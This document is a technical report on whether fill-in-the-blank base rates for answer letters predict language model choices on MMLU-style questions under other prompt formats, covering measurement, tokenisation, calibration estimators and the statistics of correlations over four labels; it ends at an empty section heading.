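# Do cloze base rates predict what a language model chooses under other prompt formats?

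## Base rates, prompt formats and the claim to be tested

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) coming next in a text. Researchers often test these models by giving them a multiple-choice question with lettered options and checking which letter the model makes most probable. A letter's probability depends partly on the question and partly on the letter's base rate, which is the probability the model would give it if the question were missing.

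Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Reasoning Beyond Bias* that base rates measured with fill-in-the-blank prompts predict a model's choices on real questions, even when those questions have a quite different format. If that is right, a researcher can use a couple of dozen empty prompts to detect when a test result is partly an artefact of the answer letters. How well the claim holds depends on what "predict" means and on how the researcher asks the question.

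### One question in four formats

*The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), published two months earlier, uses the example question "What element is most common among the Jovian Planets?", with the options (A) hydrogen, (B) helium, (C) carbon and (D) oxygen. A researcher can put this question to a model in at least four ways.

A cloze prompt gives the question and the labelled options, then ends with "the best answer choice is (". The researcher compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and records the most probable of the four as the model's choice. This is the label a with the highest P(a | Q, C), where Q is the question and C is the set of labelled options.

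A counterfactual prompt is a set of four prompts, one for each answer label. The first ends "answer choice A is the", and the others replace A with B, C or D. After each, the researcher measures the probability of the same word, "best", which Moore and colleagues call the canary. The recorded choice is the label a with the highest P(best | Q, C, a). The model never has to produce a letter, because the letter is already in the prompt.

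Chain of thought, or reasoning before the answer, can precede either kind of query. Moore and colleagues combined it with counterfactual prompts in their August 2024 paper. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step", let the model write up to 100 tokens, and then asked it, for each option in turn, whether it believed that option was the most correct, with "Yes" as the canary. They repeated this ten times per question and recorded the label with the highest average probability of "Yes". The reasoning affects the recorded answer only by changing the probabilities that come after it; no answer is extracted from the text itself.

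The fourth way is to ask for a written answer. The model generates text, and a person or program records which option the model gives, so "Hydrogen, since these are gas giants" counts as A. This is the closest of the four to ordinary use of a chatbot. Unlike comparing four numbers, it requires a rule for replies that give no option or more than one.

### "Cloze" and "counterfactual" in other papers

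Both names have other meanings in the literature. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) use "cloze prompting" for a format in which the prompt contains only the question, without the options. The researcher scores each candidate answer, such as "Hydrogen" or "Helium", by how probable its full text is as a continuation. They use "multiple choice prompting" for the format that lists the options and has the model predict a letter. Moore and colleagues call that second format cloze, and the rest of this report uses "cloze" in their sense.

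The difference in usage has already caused one mistake. In the June 2024 paper, Moore and colleagues cite Robinson and Wingate as having found problems with some cloze tests and as recommending counterfactual prompting instead. Robinson and Wingate's paper recommends multiple choice prompting and does not mention counterfactual prompting. It reports that multiple choice prompting raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, by an average of 9.7 percentage points over 20 datasets. That result supports cloze prompts in Moore and colleagues' sense and has no bearing on counterfactual prompts.

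Here, "counterfactual" prompts vary the answer under consideration and keep any people in the question the same. The term more often describes prompts in which a researcher changes a person's attributes, such as race or age, and checks whether the output changes.

### Why a letter can be likely before any question

When researchers score full answer texts, a common phrase gets a higher probability than a rare one whether or not it answers the question. Robinson and colleagues describe a standard correction that divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after the bare string "Answer: ", which is in effect the answer's base rate.

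One might hope that letters escape this, since A, B, C and D are equally short and equally grammatical. They do not escape it. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and the most probable token was "A", for pizza. They reversed the order, and it was still "A", now for French beans. (This could be a preference for the letter or for the first place in the list. The example cannot separate the two, because A came first both times.)

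The letter "A" is also the English article, and many sentences and documents begin with it, so on an empty prompt it will be much more probable than B, C or D. Moore and colleagues therefore measure base rates not on empty text but on a multiple-choice item with the question removed and the same content in every option. The base rate of an answer is the probability a model gives its token when the prompt has the form of the task and no content that favours any answer. A cloze base rate is one measured with a cloze prompt.

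Moore and colleagues compare base rates with what they call overt behaviour, meaning the choices a model makes on real questions under a stated format. The term overstates how visible these choices are, because in both of their papers they too are comparisons of token probabilities, which no user would see.

A base rate could matter for some questions and not for others. Suppose that a model's base rates, rescaled so that the four labels sum to one, are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, and that the content of a question multiplies these numbers. If D is correct but the model has learned little about the subject, the content might multiply D's score by only 1.5. That raises it to 0.3, and the model still picks A. If the model has learned more and the factor is 3, D's score rises to 0.6 and the model picks D. Real models may not combine base rates and content this simply. But in any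 scheme of this kind, the base rate decides the answer only when the question is hard for the model, so a forecast that works for a weak model may fail for a strong one with the same base rates.

Counterfactual prompts were supposed to avoid the problem altogether. As Moore and colleagues argue, every option is judged on the same token, so the labels' unequal base rates should not enter the comparison. Bayes' rule makes the idea more precise. If a model's probabilities were consistent across the two wordings, then

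P(A | best) ∝ P(A) × P(best | A).

The left side corresponds to the cloze prompt and the last factor to the counterfactual prompt. Counterfactual prompting leaves out the factor P(A), which is roughly the letter's base rate.

A language model need not be consistent in this way, though. The probability of the canary can also vary with the label. For example, "best" may be more likely after "answer choice C is the" than after "answer choice A is the", even when all the options are blank. The canary's probability after each label when the options are blank is the counterfactual base rate, and it may not rank the labels in the same order as the cloze base rate.

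### What the claim could mean

Moore and colleagues took their real questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. MMLU has no required prompt format, so two published scores for the same model may come from different formats.

The claim appears in the August 2024 paper as a justification of method. Moore and colleagues say they measured base rates with cloze prompts because earlier work had found these "predictive of overt behavior for both cloze and CF [counterfactual] evaluation". The earlier work is their own June paper, and its evidence for counterfactual prompts is weak. For four of its five models, base rates correlated much less strongly with accuracy under counterfactual prompts than under cloze prompts. No model in either paper had many more than ten billion parameters. The August paper was revised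 in 2025 as *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast*, and its abstract still described the biases as "predictive of model preference", now explicitly including chain of thought.

"Predictive" can bear at least three meanings here, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

- The base rate ranks the labels. On this reading the letter that is most probable on an empty prompt is also the letter that the model picks too often on real questions. Direction matters a great deal. The August paper reports a strong correlation for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, but the correlation is negative, so that the model chose labels with higher base rates less often. A researcher who had measured those base rates and warned colleagues about the letter at the top would have warned them about the wrong letter.
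- The base rate gives the size of the bias. A lopsided set of base rates should then go with a large excess of one letter among the answers, and a nearly even set with a small one. A correlation coefficient cannot establish this, because it ignores scale. Base rates of 28, 26, 24 and 22% correlate perfectly with answer shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and they would correlate just as perfectly with shares of 28, 26, 24 and 22%.
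- The base rate causes the bias. Moore and colleagues lean this way in June, when they write that near-perfect correlations in three models suggest "a strong causal link". But a model's probability on an empty prompt is not a component that real questions pass through on the way to an answer. It is one more output of the same network. The empty prompt and the real question may both reflect something else the model learned in training, and in that case the two would move together without either driving the other. To show a cause, someone would have to change the base rate, leave as much else as possible alone, and see whether the choices follow.

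Evidence can also settle any of these for one format and leave it open for the rest. The cloze case is easy because the researcher measures the base rate and the choice with nearly the same prompt and compares the same four tokens. Predicting counterfactual choices from a cloze base rate involves a different token, and predicting a written answer involves no comparison of tokens.

### What a working forecast would be good for

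Cloze base rates are attractive mostly because measuring them takes little compute. There are 24 ways to order four letters, so 24 short prompts are enough to measure a cloze base rate in every order. MMLU has 14,042 questions by the August paper's count. Counterfactual prompting runs the model four times per question, or 56,168 times in all, and generating ten passages of reasoning per question produces 140,420 texts. Moore and colleagues report using 100 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, for the experiments in the August paper.

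Their example of the harm a base rate can do is about measuring character rather than knowledge. In a yes-or-no questionnaire on violence, "yes" might indicate a violent attitude more often than a peaceful one. If "yes" is simply the more likely word for the model, the model will score as violent. If the questions are reversed so that "yes" mostly indicates peacefulness, the same model may score as peaceful without any change in its attitudes, because the score would reflect the base rate of "yes".

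The example is hypothetical, but researchers do give models such questionnaires. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports how six language models responded to a validated questionnaire on everyday conflict.

The ranking reading would be enough for a researcher in that position, because knowing that "yes" has a higher base rate than "no" is reason enough to balance the items. Correcting the scores afterwards requires more information. To subtract the base rate's effect from a result, a researcher needs to know the size of the bias in the format that produced the result. If the sign of the correlation can differ between models, as the negative correlation for Llama 3.1 suggests it might, a correction could make the score less accurate.

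A researcher can also test for the confound directly, without the forecast, by presenting every item in both directions. For a questionnaire of ten or twenty items, this takes little more compute than measuring base rates. The forecast is more useful when the direct test takes a lot of compute, as with a large benchmark or long reasoning before each answer. However, those cases also differ most from the prompt used to measure the base rate.

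*Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* found that the text the models generated often diverged from their internal preference for violent responses. So even if a base rate predicts the choices researchers read from probabilities, it may not predict the text people see.

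## Measuring a base rate

To measure a cloze base rate for four answer letters, a researcher needs 24 short prompts and a model whose next-token probabilities she can read. The first four steps below follow Moore and colleagues, and the fifth makes results comparable between models and prompts.

1. Write a prompt in the format of the task, leave out the question, and put the same filler word in every option.
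2. Run the model on it and read the probability of each label as the next token.
3. Repeat this for all 24 orderings of the labels.
4. Average each label's 24 probabilities.
5. Divide each average by the sum of the four averages, so that the results add up to one.

If T_π is the prompt with the labels in order π, the average and the rescaled base rate of label a are

b(a) = (1/24) Σ_π P(a | T_π)  and  B(a) = b(a) / [b(A) + b(B) + b(C) + b(D)].

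### What to leave in the prompt

The prompt needs enough of the task's format for "A" to be a label rather than the English article. Moore and colleagues' June 2024 template begins "Select an answer choice (A) choice (B) choice (C) choice (D) choice" and ends with the opening bracket of their cloze format, after which an "A" is almost certainly a label.

No filler is entirely neutral, though. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) looked at tasks in which a model judges whether one text follows from another or answers it. When "N/A" replaced both texts, Google's PaLM 2 leaned towards "entailment", and they suspect that the model treated the identical strings as a match. Using random words instead of "N/A" also gave a skewed estimate. Four options that all read "choice" could introduce a similar bias, which a researcher using only one template would not notice.

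### Separating the letter from its place

Asking more questions does not remove the ambiguity of GPT-3's "A" in the pizza example if the labels stay in one order. In *PageRecall* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions from scientific papers, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions. D was also the last option, so its higher count could reflect either the letter or its position.

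Across all 24 orderings, each letter appears in each position six times, so no letter benefits from its usual position in the list. The researcher can also average the same readings by position instead of by letter, which gives the position bias without running the model again.

Averaging over label orderings can make forecasts less accurate. In a benchmark such as MMLU, A always comes first, so the model's choices reflect both label bias and position bias. Suppose a model has a slight label bias towards B and a strong position bias towards the first place. Its averaged base rate will be highest for B, but it will pick A too often on real questions. I would therefore report the base rates from the alphabetical ordering next to the average, since that ordering most resembles the real questions.

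How much this matters depends on the model. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work in which label bias was the larger of the two. In that work, LLaMA-30B chose A most often (34.6% of 1,000 balanced items) and GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C (32.3%).

### Averages, logarithms and rescaling

Moore and colleagues average raw probabilities. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), a method for correcting response bias, averages log-probabilities instead. The two averages can rank labels differently. For example, if label A has probability 0.90 in one ordering and 0.02 in another, while label B has 0.08 and 0.60, the raw averages are 0.46 for A and 0.34 for B. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.13 for A and 0.22 for B.

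Using log probabilities instead of raw ones can also change correlations, even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose the base rates for A to D are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the model answers real questions with A 25% of the time, B 35%, C 25% and D 15%. The correlation between base rates and answer shares is 0.05 with raw probabilities and 0.38 with their logarithms. If the effects of base rates and question content multiply, logarithms are the natural scale because they make those effects add. But if a label is nearly impossible in one ordering, that ordering can greatly lower the label's average log probability. It's safest to choose the scale before looking at any answers.

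Rescaling divides the four labels' probabilities by their total, so it doesn't change their ranking or their correlation with other measurements. It matters when researchers compare two models or two templates, because the labels may receive 90% of the probability in one case and 0.02% in the other. Researchers should also report the total, because the rescaled numbers don't show it.

The order of steps 4 and 5 can also matter. If the labels receive half the probability in one ordering and a ten-thousandth in each of the other 23, an average taken before rescaling reflects almost only that one ordering, so the position bias returns. Rescaling within each ordering before averaging prevents this.

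### Which token is the letter?

Llama 3.1's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, has separate tokens for "D" and " D" (the letter with a space before it). The natural next token includes the space if the prompt ends with "Answer:", but not if the prompt already ends with a space.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions on 15 models. In the main comparison, on MMLU without worked examples, accuracy differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, but that was enough to change which model came first. The difference grew to 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B when the options came before the question, and it reached 11.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the convention mattered more than the order of the options. These results concern accuracy and calibration, but a base rate comes from the same next-token probabilities,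 and I see no reason for it to be less sensitive to the convention.

The June template ends with a bracket, so the researcher measures the probability of the letter without a leading space. This is slightly artificial if the tokeniser has a single token for "(A", because the bracket and letter would seldom have been separate tokens in ordinary training text. Bhatt and Ivanova add the probabilities of the letter with and without a leading space, which is a sensible default when both could occur. Numbered options don't have these two versions in Llama 3.1, because its tokeniser always separates a digit from the space before it.

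### The August template and its tiny probabilities

In August 2024 Moore and colleagues changed the template to match the conversational prompts of their new experiments. The new template has the word QUESTION in place of the question and the word CHOICE after each label, and it ends "I believe the correct answer is choice". Llama 3.1 8B ranked the labels A, D, B, C under this template. The average probability of a label was about 0.004%, so the four labels had a combined probability of about 0.016%.

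Moore and colleagues suggest that the identical options suppressed all four labels. That may be part of the cause, but the options in the June template were identical too. The low figure is also odd because "choice" already precedes a label four times in the prompt, and language models are good at continuing such patterns. Another possible cause is tokenisation. The natural next token after "choice" is " A", with a leading space, so the probability of "A" without the space would be very small. The paper does not specify which token it used, so this is only a guess, but it can be checked by rerunning the prompt and reading the probabilities of both tokens.

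Moore and colleagues argue that the low level does no harm, since only the relative probabilities of the labels matter in a task with limited options. Numerically they have a point. A model computes a score z, called a logit, for every token and turns the scores into probabilities, and for any two labels

ln [P(A) / P(D)] = z_A − z_D.

The other tokens drop out of this difference, so a ratio between two tiny probabilities is as well defined as a ratio between two large ones. Rounding limits the precision of the ratio in both cases. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, logits between 8 and 16 come in steps of 1/16, and one step changes the ratio by about 6%. A researcher who runs a model in that format should treat labels within one step of each other as tied.

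I'm less convinced that the ratio means the same thing at that level. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the probability outside the listed answers can affect a choice. Let m be the sum of the listed answers' probabilities. Some of the remaining 1 − m may belong to other ways of writing the same answers, such as "bathtub" for "whirlpool bath" or, with letters, " A" for "A". Counting those versions cannot change the top answer if

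1 − m < P(top answer) − P(second answer).

In their example, the top two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, and everything else has 0.10. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to the second answer, it would reach only 0.45, so the ranking would hold. Under the August template, everything else has 0.99984, and the gap between the top two answers is at most 0.00016. The leftover probability is at least 6,000 times too large to meet the condition, so the ranking may be right but isn't guaranteed.

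When a label is a very unlikely continuation, the model assigns nearly all the probability to something else, and the four numbers show only which label is least unlikely. On a real question, where a label is the expected continuation, the ranking may have other causes. Moore and colleagues cite the correlation between these small differences and the model's choices as evidence that the differences matter, but that correlation was negative, so it hardly supports the ranking.

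A researcher can raise the total by adding worked examples to the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt listed the options and included two examples, instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) met the condition in at least 95% of cases. But the answers in the examples also bias the model's choices. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews, three positive and then one negative, and it classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative.

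### Two older estimators

Zhao and colleagues were trying to correct exactly this kind of bias. They keep the whole prompt, examples included, and replace only the new input with something content-free. With two example reviews, one negative and one positive, and "N/A" as the review to classify, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% instead of the 50% one would want. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its content-free value:

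score(a) = P(a | x, C) / P(a | content-free input, C),

where x is the real input and C is the rest of the prompt. They rescale the label probabilities to sum to one and average over three content-free inputs: "N/A", a mask marker and the empty string.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, were concerned with answers in words, where a rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" starts at a disadvantage. They divide by the probability of the answer after a short string typical of the task, which they call a domain premise:

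score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | domain premise).

The logarithm of this score is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. For "The bar closed because", the domain premise is just "because". Holtzman and colleagues first tried dividing by the probability of the answer with no context, but found that these estimates "vary wildly", partly because models are not trained to estimate the probability of an excerpt on its own.

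The three denominators are all base rates in a loose sense, but they measure different things. Contextual calibration measures the bias of one particular prompt, so it changes when the prompt's examples change. The domain-conditional score measures how common an answer's wording is in that kind of text, and it works when every question has different answers. Moore and colleagues' measure captures the bias towards a label in a list of options, after averaging out the effect of position. It cannot detect a bias towards common wording, because their options have no wording of their own.

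For tasks with two labels, *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reduces five corrections of this family to a single rule, which predicts "positive" when the log-odds of "positive" over "negative" exceed a reference value c. The corrections differ only in how they set c. They may use a content-free input, random words from the task's domain, or the mean over a batch of real inputs. The batch mean, from Zhou and colleagues, avoids the problem with "N/A", but it is computed from the model's behaviour on the real questions, which a base rate is supposed to predict.

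Holtzman and colleagues also tried using the denominator alone, always choosing the answer that was most probable after the domain premise. On a set of yes-or-no questions, this scored 62.2% with the 2.7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and 37.8% with the 6.7- and 175-billion versions. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if two of the models always answered "yes" and the other two always answered "no". A base rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the base rates of other sizes of the same model.

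### When two templates disagree

Suppose a researcher measures the same model with two templates, one ending in a bracket and one ending in the word "choice", and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Label | Bracket template, average | Rescaled | Word template, average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.00004 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.00002 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
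| D | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.00009 | 0.45 |

She then runs counterfactual prompts on real questions, and the model chooses A 30% of the time, B 26%, C 24% and D 20%. The bracket template's base rates correlate with these shares at 0.99 and the word template's at −0.76. The correlation therefore depends on the template as well as the model. If she had used only one template, she would have reported either an almost perfect forecast, with the bracket template, or a reversal, with the word template.

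The disagreement between the templates, which she can measure before running a single real question, already limits what they can forecast. Subtract the mean from each set of four numbers and treat the result as a vector. The correlation between two sets is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If both templates correlate with the model's choices at ρ or better, each lies within an angle of arccos ρ of the choices, so they lie within twice that angle of each other. Their correlation r with each other must therefore satisfy

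r ≥ 2ρ² − 1, or equivalently ρ ≤ √((1 + r) / 2).

In the invented example, the two templates correlate with each other at r = −0.79, so they cannot both correlate with any third format at more than 0.32. For both to reach 0.9, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.62. These limits apply regardless of how the model works.

One of the templates may still forecast well, but then the finding is about that template. The researcher has to name it before she sees the choices, or she could pick whichever template happened to fit. She can claim that "the model's base rates" forecast another format only if those rates stay roughly the same across templates.

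With only four labels, cloze templates can agree by chance. Two unrelated rankings share a top letter one time in four, while four unrelated rankings all share one only once in 64. So I would use at least four templates, varying the filler word, the punctuation around the labels and the closing words, and measure each letter's probability with and without a leading space. If the top letter changes between templates, there is no stable ranking to forecast with. If it stays the same but the proportions shift a lot, the base rates might still show which letter the model will favor, but not by how much. Agreement between templates is only a minimum requirement, because their base rates could still fail to predict counterfactual choices.

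Moore and colleagues' results don't show whether their two templates agree. Label A had the highest base rate in all five models in the June paper and in Llama 3.1 in the August paper, which is weak evidence that they do. But the two papers used different models as well as different templates, and neither gives base rates for one model under both templates.

### How stable measured biases have been

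The choice of content-free input affects how well calibration works. Zhao and colleagues (2021) report that the accuracy of calibrated sentiment classification ranged from 69.1% with "the" as the input to 79.4% with "the man.", against 66.5% without calibration. For news topics, accuracy ranged from 57.3% with "abc" to 66.5% with the average of their three standard inputs, against 48.5% without calibration. Every input improved accuracy on both tasks, so the estimates had something real in common, but the best input for one task was mediocre for the other.

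Bhatt and Ivanova provide the most direct recent evidence on prompt formats. They estimated each label's mean log-probability on a sample of real questions, subtracted it as a correction, and then tried the same correction under a different prompt format for the same model and dataset. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 65 of 624 transfers (10.42%) succeeded, and on average the transferred correction did not improve accuracy. The formats were fairly similar. One was a bare question, one added a line of instructions, and one added two worked examples. In all three, the researchers read the label's probability directly.

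That success rate probably makes the biases look less stable than they are. Where the correction originally gained only a few tenths of a percentage point, as on much of MMLU, random variation could easily push a transfer below 80%. The test also concerns the size of the bias, and a ranking could stay the same even if the size changed. Still, if corrections rarely carry over between three formats this similar, a forecast from cloze prompts to counterfactual ones should not be trusted without evidence.

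Their comparison with contextual calibration is stronger evidence against content-free prompts in particular, because the format stayed the same in that comparison. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, dividing by the content-free probabilities raised accuracy on all the yes-or-no datasets, by between 6.6 and 11.8 percentage points. On the four MMLU subject groups, it lowered accuracy by between 9.5 and 14 points and made the answers far more lopsided. For the humanities questions, the distance from an even spread of letters rose from 0.125 to 0.534, on a scale where 0.75 means the model always gives the same letter. The content-free prompts evidently measured a different preference among the letters from the one that affected answers to the real questions. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points.

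A prior can strongly influence a model's answers even when individual measurements of it are unreliable. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) had models label the emotions in tweets and Reddit comments. They estimated what a model would answer without learning from examples by giving it examples with random labels. These estimates varied considerably from run to run, but when the models got correctly labelled examples, their answers still resembled the random-label estimates more than they resembled the correct labels. The variation between runs is a good reason to average over several templates.

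### Models behind a commercial interface

All of this assumes that the researcher can read token probabilities. With an open-weight model, which she can download and run, she can read all of them. Companies that host models decide what their interfaces return. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues could read GPT-3's probabilities through OpenAI's interface. *Mind the Gap* left out proprietary models in 2025 because their interfaces do not provide the full set of next-token scores. *GYROval*, from September 2026, treats reordering the options as the only workable remedy for label bias when a hosted model returns only text. Researchers can check a model's current documentation to see whether its interface returns probabilities.

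An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may be enough if the labels hold most of the probability under the template. It would probably be useless for the August template, because tokens with a probability of 4 in 100,000 are unlikely to be among those returned.

If the interface returns only text, the researcher can sample replies to the empty prompts and count the letters. *SCOPE* (2025) estimates position bias similarly, by recording a model's choices on many meaningless prompts. If nearly every reply is a letter, 100 samples for each of the 24 orderings give each letter's overall share a standard error of about one percentage point. At the August level, she would see a letter about once in 6,000 samples. She could instruct the model to reply with a single letter, but that would change the template, and she would be measuring a base rate for written answers, which might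 not match the one for first-token probabilities.

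## Choosing a test of the forecast

A researcher could use a model's base rates to predict the share of all choices that each label receives, the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer carries each label (label-split accuracy), or its choice on each question. Moore and colleagues correlated base rates with label-split accuracy in a June 2024 paper and with label shares in an August paper, so the correlations in the two papers don't measure quite the same thing.

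### What each outcome confuses with knowledge

Label shares are the easiest to collect, because counting letters doesn't require the correct answers. But a model that answers every question correctly will reproduce any imbalance in the answer key. The system in *PageRecall*, for example, seemed to overuse D. Its developers then asked each question again with the option texts reversed and rotated, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but the system still chose D for 20 of the 50 questions. Only four of the final answers were wrong, so at least 16 of the 20 D answers were correct, which means part of the apparent preference came from the answer key.

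Label-split accuracy doesn't depend on how many correct answers carry each letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, prefer it to counting the model's choices for that reason, and they measure bias as the standard deviation of the four accuracies. But if the questions whose correct answer is D happen to be easy, accuracy on them will be high even if the model has no preference for D. An average MMLU subject has about 246 questions, or 62 per letter, so an accuracy near 50% for one letter has a standard error of about six percentage points.

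Zheng and colleagues also show how to remove the effect of question difficulty. They asked LLaMA-30B the same MMLU questions four times, each time moving every correct answer to a different letter. The model scored 68.2% with the correct answers at A, 54.1% at B, 50.1% at C and 41.2% at D. Since the questions were the same, difficulty can't explain the 27-point gap between A and D.

Even then, label-split accuracy doesn't show which letters the model chose when it was wrong. The model's choice on each question does, and a researcher can compute the other two outcomes from these choices. But a capable model's choices mostly follow the correct answers. A forecast from base rates alone names the same letter every time, so it can't be right more often than the model picks that letter. To be useful for predicting individual choices, the forecast also has to use the correct answer.

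### A perfect correlation with almost no bias

A simple mixture model separates knowledge from guessing. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses on the rest. If c_a is the share of correct answers with label a, and g_a is that label's share of the guesses, then the label's share of all choices is

s_a = k c_a + (1 − k) g_a.

If the correct answers are spread equally over the four letters and the guessing shares are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the label shares depend on k as follows.

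| Fraction known, k | A | B | C | D | Correlation with guessing shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.2525 | 0.2495 | 0.2495 | 0.2485 | 1 |

At k = 0.8 the model gives A only five percentage points more than its fair share, and at k = 0.99 the bias has almost disappeared. The correlation r stays at 1 throughout, because with equal c_a the label shares are a linear function of the guessing shares, so r doesn't measure the size of the bias. The slope of that function, 1 − k, does measure it, and so does the fraction of choices that would have to move to another letter to match the answer key. That fraction falls from 25% at k = 0 to 5% at k = 0.8 and 0.25% at k = 0.99.

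An uneven answer key can reverse the sign of the correlation. Moore and colleagues' June paper gives the average shares of correct answers across MMLU subjects as 0.231 for A, 0.245 for B, 0.254 for C and 0.270 for D. With the same guessing shares and k = 0.95, the model's label shares are 0.244, 0.243, 0.251 and 0.262. These correlate with the guessing shares at −0.64, although the model still picks A half the time when it guesses. The reversal occurs only if the model knows more than about 92% of the answers, so it affects strong models. Subtracting each letter's share of correct answers from its share of choices before computing the correlation brings it back to 0.999.

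### What four points can prove

A correlation over four answer labels is very weak evidence because it rests on only four points. Subtracting the mean from four numbers leaves only three that can vary freely, so the centered base rates and the centered label shares are vectors in three-dimensional space, and r is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that the base rates are unrelated to the choices and that the label shares vary normally around equal values. The vector for the label shares is then equally likely to point in any direction. Archimedes proved that two parallel planes cutting a sphere mark off a band whose area depends only on the distance between the planes, so every value of r between −1 and 1 is equally likely.

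Student (1908), in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, reached the same result by experiment. (Student was the pen name of the statistician William Gosset.) He drew 750 samples of four from records of the height and middle-finger length of 3,000 criminals. To make the true correlation zero, he paired the heights in one sample with the finger lengths in the next. The 750 values of r were spread almost evenly from −1 to 1. From this he guessed a general formula for n points with no true correlation, which turned out to be right for normal data:

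density of r ∝ (1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2).

With n = 4 the exponent is zero, so the density of r is flat and the two-sided p-value of a correlation over four labels is 1 − |r|. Even a correlation of 0.9 has a p-value of 0.10, and it takes a correlation of 0.95 to reach the customary 0.05. The mean of r² is 1/3, so four irrelevant numbers will on average account for a third of the variance in the label shares.

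A permutation test avoids the assumption of normality by comparing the observed r with the values from every reassignment of the four base rates to the letters. There are only 24 reassignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, which doubles to 0.08 for a two-sided test. Ties raise this minimum. If a model gives A a base rate of 0.97 and the other three letters 0.01 each, six of the 24 reassignments are identical to the original, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.25. In effect, the test then shows only whether the same letter comes first in both lists.

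Squaring r also discards its sign, so correlations of −0.96 and 0.96 both give an r² of 0.92. Moore and colleagues' August paper summarises its correlations for Llama 3.1 as r² and mentions only later that the strong ones are negative.

### Why 57 subjects are not 57 tests

One way to get more out of four labels is to repeat the correlation on many sets of questions. Moore and colleagues compute one r for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The August paper combines them with Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

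z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The researcher averages the z values and converts the result back to a correlation. Strube, in *Averaging Correlation Coefficients*, describes earlier work in which averaging z was less biased than averaging r directly. Strube also found z less sensitive to differences among the correlations. But the stretching gives values near 1 or −1 a lot of weight. Three subjects with correlations of 0.99, 0.99 and −0.5 have a plain average of 0.49 and a Fisher average of 0.92. With four points per subject, values near 1 are common by chance, so a researcher should also show the individual correlations, as Moore and colleagues do.

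If the 57 subjects were independent, averaging their correlations would give a powerful test. With no true correlation, Fisher's z for a correlation over four points has a standard deviation of 0.91, so the average of 57 would have a standard error of 0.12. An average r beyond about ±0.23 would then be significant at the 5% level.

But the subjects aren't independent, since they all come from one model and use the same four base rates. If the model overuses the same letters in every subject, for reasons unrelated to its base rates, every subject gives roughly the same r. That shared value is a single draw from the flat distribution between −1 and 1. It will be above 0.23 or below −0.23 77% of the time, so the test's false positive rate is 77% instead of the intended 5%.

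This is an extreme case, but real models do carry biases from one subject to another. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B leaned towards A and B across benchmarks, while GPT-3.5-Turbo leaned towards C and B. Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of measurements per group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 57 subjects and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 29, so the 57 subjects carry about as much information as two independent ones.

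Psychologists face the same problem when they test whether people can predict which words they will remember, as Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues (2014) discuss in *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy*. Researchers usually compute one correlation per participant between predictions and memory, then test whether the average differs from zero. Murayama and colleagues give the hypothetical example of 1,000 participants who all study the same list. Even if predictions are worthless for words in general, they will be slightly better or worse than chance for this particular list, and with 1,000 participants the test will very probably find the difference significant. In their simulations, the false-alarm rate sometimes reached extreme levels, such as 30%. Adding participants makes false alarms more likely, because it measures the chance effect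 of the list more precisely. Adding MMLU subjects causes the same problem, because it measures the chance effect of the same four answer letters more precisely.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

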